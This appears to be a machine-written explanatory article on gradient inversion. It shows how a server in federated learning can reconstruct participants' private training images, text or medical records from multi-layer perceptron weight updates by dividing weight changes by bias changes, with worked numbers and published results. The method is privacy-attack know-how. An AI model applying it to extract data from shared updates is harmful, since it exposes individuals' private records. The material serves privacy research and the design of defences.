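# Recovering private training inputs from weight updates in multi-layer perceptrons, and why the method fails for convolutional networks

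## What participants in shared training send, and what a server can see

Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of private training data from the messages that people or organisations exchange when they train one neural network together. The participants may be a few hospitals or several million phones. Each keeps its own records, calculates how the network's internal numbers should change to fit those records better, and sends only the changes. For years most people in the field considered the changes safe to share, but in some networks simple arithmetic can recover the original record from them. How much of the record it can recover depends mostly on how the network's layers connect to their input.

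### Neurons and two kinds of layer

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation with adjustable numbers in it. A neuron takes a list of input values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then passes the weighted sum z through an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function without which a stack of layers would reduce to one linear formula. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For an image, the inputs of the first layer are the pixel values.

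In a fully connected layer, every neuron has its own weight for every input value. A 32×32 colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), which gives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. Each neuron therefore needs 3,072 weights and a bias, and a layer of 128 neurons has 393,216 weights. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a network that consists only of fully connected layers with activation functions between them.

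A convolutional layer uses small filters instead. A 3×3 filter covers a patch of nine pixels in all three channels, which takes 27 weights and one bias. At each position, the filter does the same calculation as an ordinary neuron. It then moves along by a pixel and repeats the calculation with the same 27 weights, until it has covered the whole image. Each filter's results form a grid, called a channel, and the stack of these grids is the layer's feature map. A layer with 32 filters has 864 weights.

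*Convolution*, a course page from the Swiss university EPFL, justifies this reuse by noting that a feature that helps in the top left corner of a picture will usually help in the bottom right corner too. The saving is large and grows with the image, because the number of weights in a convolutional layer does not depend on the image's width or height. The layer sizes compared below come from the first layers of the two test networks in *Fidel* (Enthoven and Al-Ars, 2021).

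| For a 32×32 colour image | Fully connected, 128 neurons | Convolutional, 32 filters of 3×3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input values behind one output value | 3,072 | 27 |
| Weights | 393,216 | 864 |
| Biases | 128 | 32 |
| Output values | 128 | 28,800 |
| Weights if the image were 64×64 | 1,572,864 | 864 |

There are 28,800 outputs because a 3×3 filter, moving one pixel at a time, fits into the image at 30×30 positions, and there are 32 filters. Most image classifiers use both convolutional and fully connected layers. The convolutions come first, usually alternating with pooling, which shrinks the feature map (for example by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring values). One or two fully connected layers then produce the classification.

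### Loss, gradient and error signal

Training starts from a measure of failure. The loss is a single number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct answer, the label. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight and bias: for each of these parameters, how fast the loss would rise if someone nudged it upward. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction,

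new w = old w − η × (gradient of w),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Practitioners rarely compute the gradient for one example at a time. They average it over a batch, a group of examples that might number anything from two to several hundred, and take one step per batch. A full pass through the data is an epoch.

The error signal of a neuron, written δ, is the derivative of the loss with respect to that neuron's weighted sum z. Training software computes δ for the last layer and then works backwards, layer by layer. *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives the standard derivation and proves that δ equals the gradient of the neuron's bias b. This is because b is added directly to z, so raising b by a tiny amount raises z by the same amount and has the same effect on the loss. Anyone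 who holds the gradient from a single example can therefore read off δ for every fully connected neuron that has a bias.

If z is negative for an example, a ReLU neuron outputs zero, and small changes in z don't change that output. δ is therefore zero, and the example contributes nothing to the gradient of that neuron's weights.

### Sending a gradient, sending changed weights

In the simplest form of shared training, a server sends the current weights and biases to each participant. Each participant computes a gradient on a batch of its own data and returns it. The server averages the gradients, takes one training step and begins the next round. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) point out in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that the scheme also runs without a server. Machines then pass gradients directly to their neighbours, and each neighbour can inspect the gradients it receives.

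The second common form comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), the Google paper that coined the term federated learning. Phones compute quickly but upload slowly, at perhaps 1 MB per second or less, and join only a few rounds a day, so it makes sense to do more work on the phone between messages. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, each participant takes many gradient steps on its own data before sending its changed weights, which the server averages with everyone else's. The one-step form, which the paper uses as its baseline, is known as FedSGD (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch procedure above). FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than FedSGD.

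A participant with n examples takes E × n / B local training steps before sending each message, where B is the batch size and E is the number of passes over its data. In one of the paper's tests, a participant with 600 handwritten digits made 20 passes in batches of 50, for a total of 240 steps.

In both forms the server ends up with a weight update, the difference between the weights it sent out and the weights that come back. After a single plain step this is just the gradient times −η, so the two messages carry the same information. After T steps it is

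update = −η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

where each gradient g belongs to a different batch and to slightly different weights. The participant sends only the total. That makes a FedAvg message harder to interpret than a FedSGD one, and demonstrations that work on a single gradient do not automatically carry over to it.

By the end of 2019, shared training was in use in consumer products. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards among the examples. The survey separates "cross-device" training, on phones and similar devices, from "cross-silo" training among 2 to 100 organisations such as hospitals or banks. A typical cross-device project selects 50 to 5,000 devices for each round from a pool of at least a million, so a given phone will probably take part only once. Hospitals can take part in every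 round, and the server can identify them. An observer can therefore collect many more updates from each hospital than from each phone.

### Why people took the updates to be private

McMahan and colleagues based their privacy argument on data minimisation, the principle of collecting only the data a task requires, which they took from a 2012 White House report on consumer data. The photographs and messages stay on the phone, and the server has no reason to keep an update after applying it. They also argued that an update cannot contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less.

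The point about information is correct, but an upper limit equal to the raw data itself does not rule out recovering all of that data. How far below the limit a real update falls is an empirical question. The authors described one bad case in a footnote. If a model's input is a count of the words a user typed, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words those were. They expected the sum of many gradients from a convolutional network to be a harder target, but acknowledged that attacks were still possible.

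This confidence predates the term federated learning. In 2015, Shokri and Shmatikov's *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* presented a system for institutions, especially hospitals, that want a joint model but are not allowed to pool their records. Each participant downloads the latest parameters, trains for one epoch on its own data and computes how much every parameter has changed. It then uploads only a fraction of those changes, either the largest ones or a random sample of those above a threshold. A server adds the uploads to the shared parameters. The paper calls the changes gradients, but they are weight updates in the sense used above because they accumulate over a whole epoch.

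The selection cost remarkably little accuracy. Shokri and Shmatikov tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, with fractions that ranged from 0.1% to 100%. These are their best results, in per cent of test images classified correctly:

| Network and data | All data pooled | 10% of changes shared | 1% shared | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
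| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.17 | 99.14 | 98.71 | 93.16 |
| Convolutional, SVHN | 92.99 | 93.12 | 89.86 | 81.82 |
| MLP, MNIST | 98.10 | 98.00 | 97.07 | 88.32 |
| MLP, SVHN | 84.76 | 83.94 | 78.33 | 51.36 |

The paper distinguishes direct leakage, where participants hand over their records, from indirect leakage through the uploaded changes. The design removes direct leakage. To limit indirect leakage, the paper relies on participants controlling what they share and sharing only a small part of their changes. It also offers differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to make the presence or absence of any single record barely detectable, and measures how much the noise reduces accuracy. But it presents the noise as optional, claiming that even without it the system gives much stronger privacy than any existing approach at the time.

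Uploading only a small percentage of the changes does not by itself protect the training data. Their MLP for MNIST has 140,106 parameters, so a 1% upload is about 1,400 numbers, more than the 1,024 pixels in one of their 32×32 digits. Whether those numbers determine the image depends on which changes the participant selects and how many examples went into them.

Even so, the belief persisted. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people had long believed gradients were safe to share, and *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) quotes a description of federated updates as private because they are "ephemeral and focused". Avent and colleagues were more careful in their survey, which credits federated learning with practical gains over collecting all the data in one place but states that the basic version offers no formal privacy guarantee.

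*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project was not extended. According to the paper, Sweden's position has since softened, provided that a project assesses its specific risks. That assessment has to begin by identifying the attacker and what information the attacker has.

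### The honest-but-curious server

The usual attacker in this literature is the server or somebody with full access to it. An honest-but-curious server follows the training protocol but tries to learn private data from what it normally receives. Geiping and colleagues allow the server to store each participant's update and process it separately. They don't allow it to change the network's architecture to make an attack easier, or to send out weights other than those of the model being trained.

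The server has the model's architecture (the type, size and order of the layers), the loss function, and the exact weights and biases it sent the participant before training. It also has the participant's update and usually the learning rate. It lacks the inputs and the labels. Under FedAvg, it also lacks the weights at each intermediate step and the way the participant divided its data into batches.

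A malicious server also tampers with the model, for instance by choosing weights that make the returned update reveal more. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), which studies single-step FedSGD, tests a passive server on an ordinary random initialisation and, separately, an active server that rewrites weights or biases before distribution. *TIGER* (2026) notes that tampering can extract much more, but participants who audit the model they receive may detect it. Valadi and colleagues add that most deployed federated systems assume an honest-but-curious server, so leakage would matter most in that case, because data could escape while every party behaves as agreed.

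A passive attack is also the hardest kind for participants to detect. Enthoven and Al-Ars observe that it leaves the training procedure untouched. The attack runs entirely on the server after the update arrives, so a participant's records of the round look the same whether or not anyone has tried to reconstruct its data.

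## Recovering one example by dividing weight changes by bias changes

Suppose a participant trains a multi-layer perceptron on a single example with one plain gradient step, then sends back its new weights and biases. An honest-but-curious server can recover the example with a subtraction and a division for each input value. It needs neither the label nor any layer after the first.

### One neuron

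Consider a neuron in the first layer, with weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The weight wₖ affects the loss only through z. Raising wₖ by a tiny amount raises z by xₖ times that amount, and the loss changes with z at the rate δ, the neuron's error signal. By the chain rule,

gradient of wₖ = δ × xₖ

The gradient of the bias is δ itself, so

xₖ = (gradient of wₖ) ÷ (gradient of b).

The later layers, the activation function, the loss and the label affect these gradients only through δ, which multiplies every entry equally and so cancels in the division. We can also treat the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The neuron's gradient is then δ times the list (x₁, …, xₙ, 1), so the attacker can read δ from the last entry.

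Take x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), weights (1, −1, 2), bias 0.1, a ReLU activation, a target of 1 and the squared loss (output − target)². Then

z = 0.2 − 0.5 + 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.6.

ReLU leaves 1.6 unchanged, so the derivative of the loss is δ = 2 × (1.6 − 1) = 1.2. The weight gradients are 0.24, 0.6 and 1.08, and the bias gradient is 1.2. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With a target of 3, δ would be −2.8 and the weight gradients would be −0.56, −1.4 and −2.52, but the division would give the same three numbers.

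### A whole layer, and weight changes instead of gradients

Every neuron in a fully connected layer receives the same input x, and each neuron j has its own error signal δⱼ. The layer's weight gradient has a row for each neuron and a column for each input value, and the entry in row j and column k is δⱼ × xₖ. Each row with a nonzero δⱼ is therefore a complete copy of the input, scaled by δⱼ.

The copies are useful if the gradients contain noise. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, suggest averaging them. The error in a copy grows as its δⱼ shrinks, so one neuron with a tiny error signal can spoil a plain average. Weighting each copy in proportion to δⱼ² avoids this.

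Qian, Nassar and Hansen (2020) proved in *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning* that, without noise, a single neuron with a bias in the first hidden layer is enough to recover an input, however many layers follow it. They then built a network with one hidden neuron and recovered photographs, as well as microscope images of white blood cells, from its gradient. The cell images have 240 × 320 pixels in three colours, or 230,400 values, and the average error per pixel stayed below 10⁻⁸.

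A server that receives changed weights can work from them directly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update changes the example neuron's weights from (1, −1, 2) to (0.976, −1.06, 1.892) and its bias from 0.1 to −0.02. The weights change by −0.024, −0.06 and −0.108, and the bias changes by −0.12. Dividing each weight change by the bias change again gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, because the factor −0.1 appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The server therefore does not need to know the learning rate. Enthoven and Al-Ars give this cancellation in general form.

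Subtracting stored weights loses some precision. In the usual 32-bit format, a weight near 1 can change only in steps of about 10⁻⁷. If the learning rate is 0.01 and δ is 0.0001, a white pixel (value 1) changes its weight by 10⁻⁶, or roughly ten steps, so the server recovers the pixel to about one digit. Weights closer to zero have smaller steps and lose less precision.

### Phong and colleagues' demonstrations

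Phong, Aono and colleagues were the first to publish this method, in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017). They used it to attack Shokri and Shmatikov's system of partial uploads, and proposed encrypting the gradients so that the server can add them without reading them.

They used a 20×20 image of a handwritten digit and a network with 400 inputs (one per pixel), 25 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The hidden layer has 400 × 25 weights and 25 biases, and the output layer has 25 × 10 weights and 10 biases. Each weight and bias has one gradient, for a total of 10,285. The 400 weight gradients of a single hidden neuron, 3.89% of the total, were enough to show the digit. Arranged as a 20×20 picture, they form the original image multiplied by δ, so a viewer can read the digit without any division.

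To get the exact value of a pixel, the server needs both the weight gradient for that pixel and the bias gradient of the same neuron. Phong and colleagues calculated that if a participant shares a random 1% of its gradients, the chance that both are included for a given pixel and neuron is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. The hidden layer has 10,000 pixel-neuron pairs, so on average the server receives both gradients for one pair in each update and learns about one of the 400 pixels exactly. The leak from a single update is minor, but it recurs in every round.

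Random selection protects the participant better than uploading the largest changes, the other rule that Shokri and Shmatikov proposed. If the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the weight change δ × xₖ is never larger in magnitude than the bias change δ. When a participant trains on one image and uploads the largest changes, any upload that contains a first-layer neuron's weight change therefore also contains that neuron's bias change, unless the two are tied. The server can then compute the corresponding pixel exactly.

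### When recovery is only partial

Without the bias gradient, the server has δ × x for an unknown δ, so it knows the input x only up to scale and sign. Enthoven and Al-Ars illustrate this with three samples whose gradients point in three distinct directions. An attacker can tell them apart by direction, although their lengths are uninformative. Zhu and Blaschko correctly remark that removing the bias term prevents the division, but the participant still sends the direction of its input.

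How much the scale and sign matter depends on the data. For an image, a wrong scale changes only the brightness, and a wrong sign produces a photographic negative. An attacker can usually correct both. If all pixel values are zero or positive, every nonzero weight gradient of the neuron has the same sign as δ, which reveals the sign, and the attacker can set the scale by assuming that the brightest pixel is white. A medical record is harder, because a blood pressure and a cholesterol reading multiplied by the same unknown number could belong to many patients. But the attacker needs to know only one nonzero value in the record, such as the patient's age or an indicator that equals 1 for the patient's sex. Dividing the weight gradient for that input by the known value gives δ, which is the bias gradient.

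A neuron with δ = 0 has a zero gradient, so the division becomes 0 ÷ 0. This often happens with ReLU. Enthoven and Al-Ars trained an MLP with 128 first-layer neurons for some rounds, gave it a single new image from MNIST or CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) and computed a reconstruction from each neuron. Most of the reconstructions they displayed were clearly recognisable, but some were completely black because the weighted sum in those neurons was negative. With one example, the attacker can use any neuron with a nonzero gradient, so the method fails only if all 128 gradients are zero.

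All the error signals also vanish if the network fits the example perfectly. Geiping and colleagues point out that no method can distinguish two inputs that both have zero gradient, and that training makes gradients much smaller. They add that an image's gradient is rarely exactly zero in practice, since training stops after a finite number of passes. The division then still works in principle, but rounding limits its accuracy.

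### Networks in which some layers have no bias

Even if a network's first layer has no bias, its input can sometimes be recovered uniquely from the gradients. Geiping and colleagues prove this in Proposition 3.1 for networks in which a later fully connected layer has a bias and every layer before it is also fully connected, with or without a bias. The layers after it can be of any type. The proof assumes that, for the biased layer and each layer before it, the derivative of the loss with respect to at least one of the layer's outputs is nonzero.

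The proof works backwards from the layer with a bias. The attacker reads the error signals from that layer's bias gradients and divides the weight gradients by them to get the layer's input, which is the output of the preceding layer. Multiplying the layer's known weights by the error signals gives the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For an active ReLU neuron in the preceding layer, this derivative equals the neuron's error signal δ, so it replaces the missing bias gradient, and dividing the neuron's weight gradient by it gives that layer's input. The attacker repeats this step until it reaches the data.

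A network with two layers is enough to try this out. The input is again (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and the first layer has two ReLU neurons without biases:

- Neuron A has weights (1, −1, 2), so z = 1.5 and its output is 1.5.
- Neuron B has weights (1, 1, −1), so z = −0.2 and its output is 0.

A final neuron with weights (1, 2), bias 0.5 and no activation function receives (1.5, 0) from the first layer and outputs 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2. With target 1 and squared loss, its error signal is 2. Its weight gradients are 3 and 0, and its bias gradient is 2. The attacker divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover the first layer's outputs, (1.5, 0). The derivatives of the loss with respect to these outputs are 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4. Neuron A's weight gradients are 0.4, 1.0 and 1.8, and dividing them by 2 gives the input, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9).

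Neuron B meets the proposition's condition, but the method fails on it. The derivative of the loss with respect to its output is 4, yet its weight gradients are all zero because the neuron is inactive and ReLU's slope there is zero. Dividing them by 4 would give (0, 0, 0), which is wrong. The proof in Geiping and colleagues' appendix assumes that the derivative with respect to the output equals the derivative with respect to the weighted sum, which is false for this neuron. Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, state a stricter condition, that some neuron must have both a nonzero derivative at its output and an activation function with a nonzero slope at its current value. The attacker can check the slope, since a recovered output of 0 means a ReLU neuron is inactive.

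For layers with a bias, Chen and Campbell's lemma also requires the bias to be nonzero. The derivation does not need this condition, because the gradient of the bias is δ for any value of the bias. Many biases start at zero, and they still leak the input on the first step as long as training can change them.

Geiping and colleagues also point out that a dishonest server, which their threat model rules out, could make reconstruction nearly trivial by placing a fully connected layer at the front of any network or by connecting the input directly to the final layer.

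### Several steps on the same example

The many local steps of federated averaging do not protect a participant that has only one example. At each step t the gradient of a first-layer neuron is δₜ × (x₁, …, xₙ, 1), where only δₜ changes from step to step. The total change is

−η × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T) × (x₁, …, xₙ, 1),

and the sum in brackets cancels as δ did before. It makes no difference if the learning rate varies between steps.

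In the running example, the first step lowers z from 1.6 to 1.348, so δ falls from 1.2 to 0.696. After two steps, the bias has changed by −0.1896 and the weights by −0.03792, −0.0948 and −0.17064. The ratios of weight change to bias change are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

The division fails if the error signals add up to zero, which requires some to be negative. That can happen with a large learning rate, when the output repeatedly jumps past the target. Geiping and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a different attack, which searches for an image whose update resembles the observed one. On a convolutional network trained with one image, 100 local steps did not harm their reconstructions, and the only failure they could produce came from a learning rate so high that training would have diverged.

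The argument requires the input to stay the same across passes, but participants who randomly crop or flip their images before each pass are in effect training on several examples. It is also exact only for the first layer. The input to a deeper layer shifts as the weights below it change, so dividing there returns a weighted average of slightly different inputs.

### Momentum, weight decay and Adam

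Few practitioners use plain gradient steps alone. The table compares five training rules on the same neuron, with the same example and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Training rule | Changes in the weights | Change in the bias | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain step | −0.024, −0.060, −0.108 | −0.120 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Two plain steps | −0.038, −0.095, −0.171 | −0.190 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Two steps with momentum 0.9 | −0.060, −0.149, −0.268 | −0.298 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 |
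| One step with weight decay 0.01 | −0.025, −0.059, −0.110 | −0.120 | 0.208, 0.491, 0.916 |
| One step with Adam | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients, called a buffer. At each step the software multiplies the buffer by a constant such as 0.9, adds the new gradient and uses the result to update the weights. If the buffer starts at zero and every gradient comes from the same example, the buffer is always a multiple of (x₁, …, xₙ, 1), and the division works as before. The buffer does start at zero in the version of federated averaging that *A New Theoretical Perspective on Data Heterogeneity in Federated Optimization* (2024) analyses, because participants reset it after their local steps.

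A participant who keeps the momentum buffer from one round to the next mixes old data into the new update. Suppose an earlier example (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) has left a buffer of (0.4, 0.05, 0.15) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. After one step on the new example, the ratios are 0.36, 0.39 and 0.74, which are a blend of 27% old example and 73% new example. If the participant takes one step per round, the server can remove the old example's contribution by subtracting 0.9 times the previous update, which it has already received.

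Weight decay, or L2 regularization, pulls every weight towards zero by adding λ × w to its gradient, where λ is a small constant. The division then returns the input plus an error of roughly λw ÷ δ, where δ is the neuron's bias gradient. Phong and colleagues recovered a noisy image in this case. The noise comes from the neuron's weights, which are usually random early in training. It grows as δ shrinks, so late in training the ratio may resemble the weights more than the input.

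But the server knows those weights, because it sent them. With weight decay, each step multiplies the old weight by (1 − ηλ) before subtracting ηδx, so after T steps

final w − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ × initial w

is again an exact multiple of x. The same formula works for the bias if it decays too. If it doesn't, the recovered input is slightly off by one common factor. The server must know η, λ and T for this, and *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) takes it as the normal case that the server knows all the settings of local training. For a single step it could even do without λ, by trying values until the copies from different neurons agree.

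Adam, by contrast, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It corrects both averages for having started at zero, then uses the corrected values to change the weight by −η × m ÷ (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant, commonly 10⁻⁸. On the first step, the change is −η × g ÷ (|g| + ε) for a gradient g, which *MineGrad* (2026) gives for participants who run Adam locally. Unless g is about as small as ε, this is approximately η with the opposite sign to g. In the running example, gradients of 0.24, 0.6, 1.08 and 1.2 all lead to a change of −0.1.

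Taking more steps on the same example does not recover the sizes of the input values. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, shows that multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a constant does not change the size of its steps, because the constant cancels between m and √v. For a first-layer weight trained on one example, the input value xₖ is such a constant. So however many steps the participant takes, the weight changes in a neuron all have the same size, except that weights whose input is zero don't change.

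The ratio preserves only the sign of each input value and the position of the zeros. For a white digit on a pure black background, this gives a silhouette in which the digit is probably still readable. For a photograph with pixel values between 0 and 1, it reveals almost nothing. However, many practitioners first subtract the average brightness from every image, which makes dark pixels negative and bright ones positive. The ratio is then +1 for every bright pixel and −1 for every dark one, so the server obtains a two-tone version of the photograph.

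Signs can be enough if the attacker has a list of candidates. *MineGrad* describes a malicious server that attacks participants who fine-tune a language model. Each token (a word or part of a word) that the server tries to recover comes from a known vocabulary. With local Adam, the attack recovered all tokens in sequences of 16, the same as with plain gradient descent. For sequences of 32, it recovered 78% with local Adam and 79% with plain gradient descent.

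The protection Adam gives also depends on who runs it. If participants send raw gradients and the server applies Adam, the server can divide the gradients as usual. If participants run Adam and keep m and v between rounds, as in the set-up of *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026), the size of the new gradient affects the update again. But Adam divides by a √v that reflects each weight's own history, and the server does not have those values.

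Results on a related problem support this. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, tried to reconstruct training images from a trained network's weights, without access to any updates. With 500 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, the reconstructions from networks trained with Adam were largely unrecognisable. Plain gradient descent gave coarse likenesses, and the newer optimizer Muon usually gave the clearest reconstructions. They give no formal privacy guarantee for Adam.

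The result for Muon is also consistent with the arithmetic of a single update. Muon rescales a layer's weight gradient as a whole table, whereas Adam rescales each entry separately. For one example, the table's entries are the products δⱼ × xₖ, and after idealised Muon rescales it, every row is still a multiple of x. A server that receives this update can recover the input up to scale and sign, as it can from any layer without a bias.

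## What remains when several examples share one update

Participants usually train on batches, and every example in a batch adds to the same gradients, so the division returns a mixture of the examples. Sometimes one example makes up almost all of the mixture.

### The mixture formula

From here on, let xᵢ stand for the whole input of example i, and δᵢ for the neuron's error signal on that example. Averaged over a batch of B examples, the gradients of a first-layer neuron are

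gradient of the weights = (δ₁x₁ + … + δ_B x_B) ÷ B

gradient of the bias = (δ₁ + … + δ_B) ÷ B

Dividing one by the other cancels B and leaves

c₁x₁ + … + c_B x_B, where cᵢ = δᵢ ÷ (δ₁ + … + δ_B).

The coefficients always add up to 1, but individual coefficients can be negative or greater than 1 because error signals can have either sign. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a weighted average of the inputs. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses the more precise term "affine combination", which allows any coefficients that sum to 1.

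Suppose a batch contains x₁ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and x₂ = (1.0, 0.3, 0.1), with error signals 1.2 and −0.4 at one neuron. The summed weight gradients are −0.16, 0.48 and 1.04, and the summed bias gradient is 0.8. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (−0.2, 0.6, 1.3), which is 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. If the inputs are pixels between 0 and 1, the server can tell that this is a mixture because −0.2 and 1.3 are out of range. A mixture can also fall within the range, however. With error signals 1.2 and 0.4, the division gives (0.4, 0.45, 0.7), which looks like an ordinary input but matches neither example.

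Because the coefficients sum to 1, the server can exactly recover any value that all the examples share. In a batch of handwritten digits, this includes the black border. In a batch of medical records, it could include a diagnosis that every patient has, which the server would learn without recovering any full record.

Error signals of opposite sign can also nearly cancel. With signals of 1.2 and −1.1, the coefficients are 12 and −11, and the division gives (−8.6, 2.7, 9.7). If the signals cancel completely, the bias gradient is zero and the division fails. The weight gradient is then a multiple of the difference x₁ − x₂.

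### How one example comes out clean

Each neuron has its own error signals, so it yields its own mixture of the inputs. A mixture isolates one example when the coefficients of all the others are zero or close to zero.

With ReLU, a neuron can happen to isolate one example, because an example contributes nothing to the gradients of a neuron it doesn't activate. If only x₁ activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns x₁ exactly, whatever the batch size. If each example had an independent 50% chance of activating a neuron, about 1% of neurons would isolate an example in a batch of 10, and practically none would in a batch of 100.

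Recovery from real data works much better than the coin-flip estimate suggests. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) tested batches of 100 on randomly initialised networks with 1,000 first-layer neurons. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, about 5% of the active neurons isolated an image. Depending on how they drew the random weights, they recovered 20–26% of the CIFAR-10 images and 20–22% of the ImageNet images with zero error, but only 4–6% of the MNIST images. The estimate is probably too low because images resemble one another, so their weighted sums in a given neuron tend to fall on the same side of zero. A neuron that is inactive for nearly all of them may still be active for one unusual image.

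Another experiment used film reviews and a network that first converts each word into a list of numbers. The first fully connected layer receives these lists, and the server can look up which word each one stands for. The counts in the last column are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Reviews in the batch | Share recovered exactly | Number recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 18 |
| 50 | 55% | 28 |
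| 100 | 25% | 25 |
| 200 | 13% | 26 |

The server recovers about 25 reviews from each batch of 50 or more, so a larger batch lowers the risk for each review.

If an example is an average of other examples in the batch, no neuron can isolate it, because a weighted sum that is positive for the average must be positive for at least one of those examples. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* credits Diana and colleagues with the general result that isolation can recover at most the corner points of the batch, which are the vertices of the smallest convex shape containing all its examples. If each example has a single input value, only the smallest and the largest are corner points. Tables with few columns are therefore harder to attack than images.

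The same paper gets past this limit by subtraction. Suppose another neuron has isolated x₁. The method infers x₁'s label from the bias gradients, and the server, which knows the network's weights, can then compute x₁'s error signal in every neuron. In the neuron with weight gradients (−0.16, 0.48, 1.04) and bias gradient 0.8, x₁ contributes 1.2 × (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to the weights and 1.2 to the bias. Subtracting leaves (−0.4, −0.12, −0.04) and −0.4, and dividing the first by the second gives x₂. Each recovered example can expose others. With a passive server, the method recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images. Other methods separate mixtures with linear algebra and do not need an isolated example.

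An example can also be recovered almost exactly when its error signal is much larger than the others. With error signals of 1.2 and 0.01, the division gives (0.207, 0.498, 0.893), which is almost x₁. Enthoven and Al-Ars, who call the small contributions "negligible gradients", show a reconstruction from a batch of three digits in which a 9 is completely recognisable and a 4 and a 5 are only faintly visible. Such recoveries may be more common late in training, when the network fits most examples well and a mislabelled or unusual one produces most of the error.

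Dropout, a common technique against overfitting, can also isolate one example's contribution at a neuron. During training it sets a different random selection of a layer's outputs to zero for each example. An example has zero error signal at any neuron where its output is dropped. If k examples activate a neuron and dropout removes each output with probability one half, the chance that exactly one remains is k ÷ 2ᵏ. That is 50% for two examples, 25% for four and about 1% for ten. Dropout also removes half of the outputs that were already isolated, so it helps the attacker mainly when several examples activate most neurons.

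### Labels that occur once

*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier without hidden layers, whose output neurons receive the data directly, and a loss that depends only on the output for the correct class. If every label in the batch is different, each output neuron has a nonzero error signal for at most one example, and the division returns that example. If a label occurs several times, its neuron returns an average of the examples in that class.

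Most classifiers meet this condition only approximately. They use softmax, which converts the outputs into probabilities, and cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. An output neuron's error signal is therefore p − 1 for an example of its class and p for any other example, where p is the probability the network assigns to that neuron's class.

An untrained network with 1,000 classes assigns each class a probability p near 0.001. In a batch of 64 examples with different labels, a neuron whose class is present returns about 1.07 times its own example minus 0.07 times the average of the other 63. For a photograph, this is close to the original. With 10 classes and a batch of five examples with different labels, the neuron returns 1.8 times its own example minus 0.8 times the average of the other four.

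Single-layer classifiers are rare for large images. According to Fowl and colleagues, one for ImageNet would need more than 150 million weights. In a deeper network, the same division at the output layer gives the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the server would still have to reconstruct the data from these.

### How much a small network revealed

Enthoven and Al-Ars measured how many images a passive server could recover from an ordinary MLP. Their MNIST network had hidden layers of 128, 128 and 64 neurons and an output layer of 10. They trained it with plain gradient descent in batches of 50, at a learning rate of 0.01. They compared the reconstructions from all the first-layer neurons with the participant's images.

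An image counted as fully revealed if its correlation with a reconstruction reached 0.98, and each image counted only once. The correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast. The threshold is 0.98 because two photographs taken in immediate succession with the same equipment can be expected to correlate at that level at best. This test is looser than exact recovery. A reconstruction that mixes 90% of one image with 10% of an unrelated image of equal contrast still has a correlation of 0.994 with the first. The count also misses some leaks, because many images below the threshold are recognisable.

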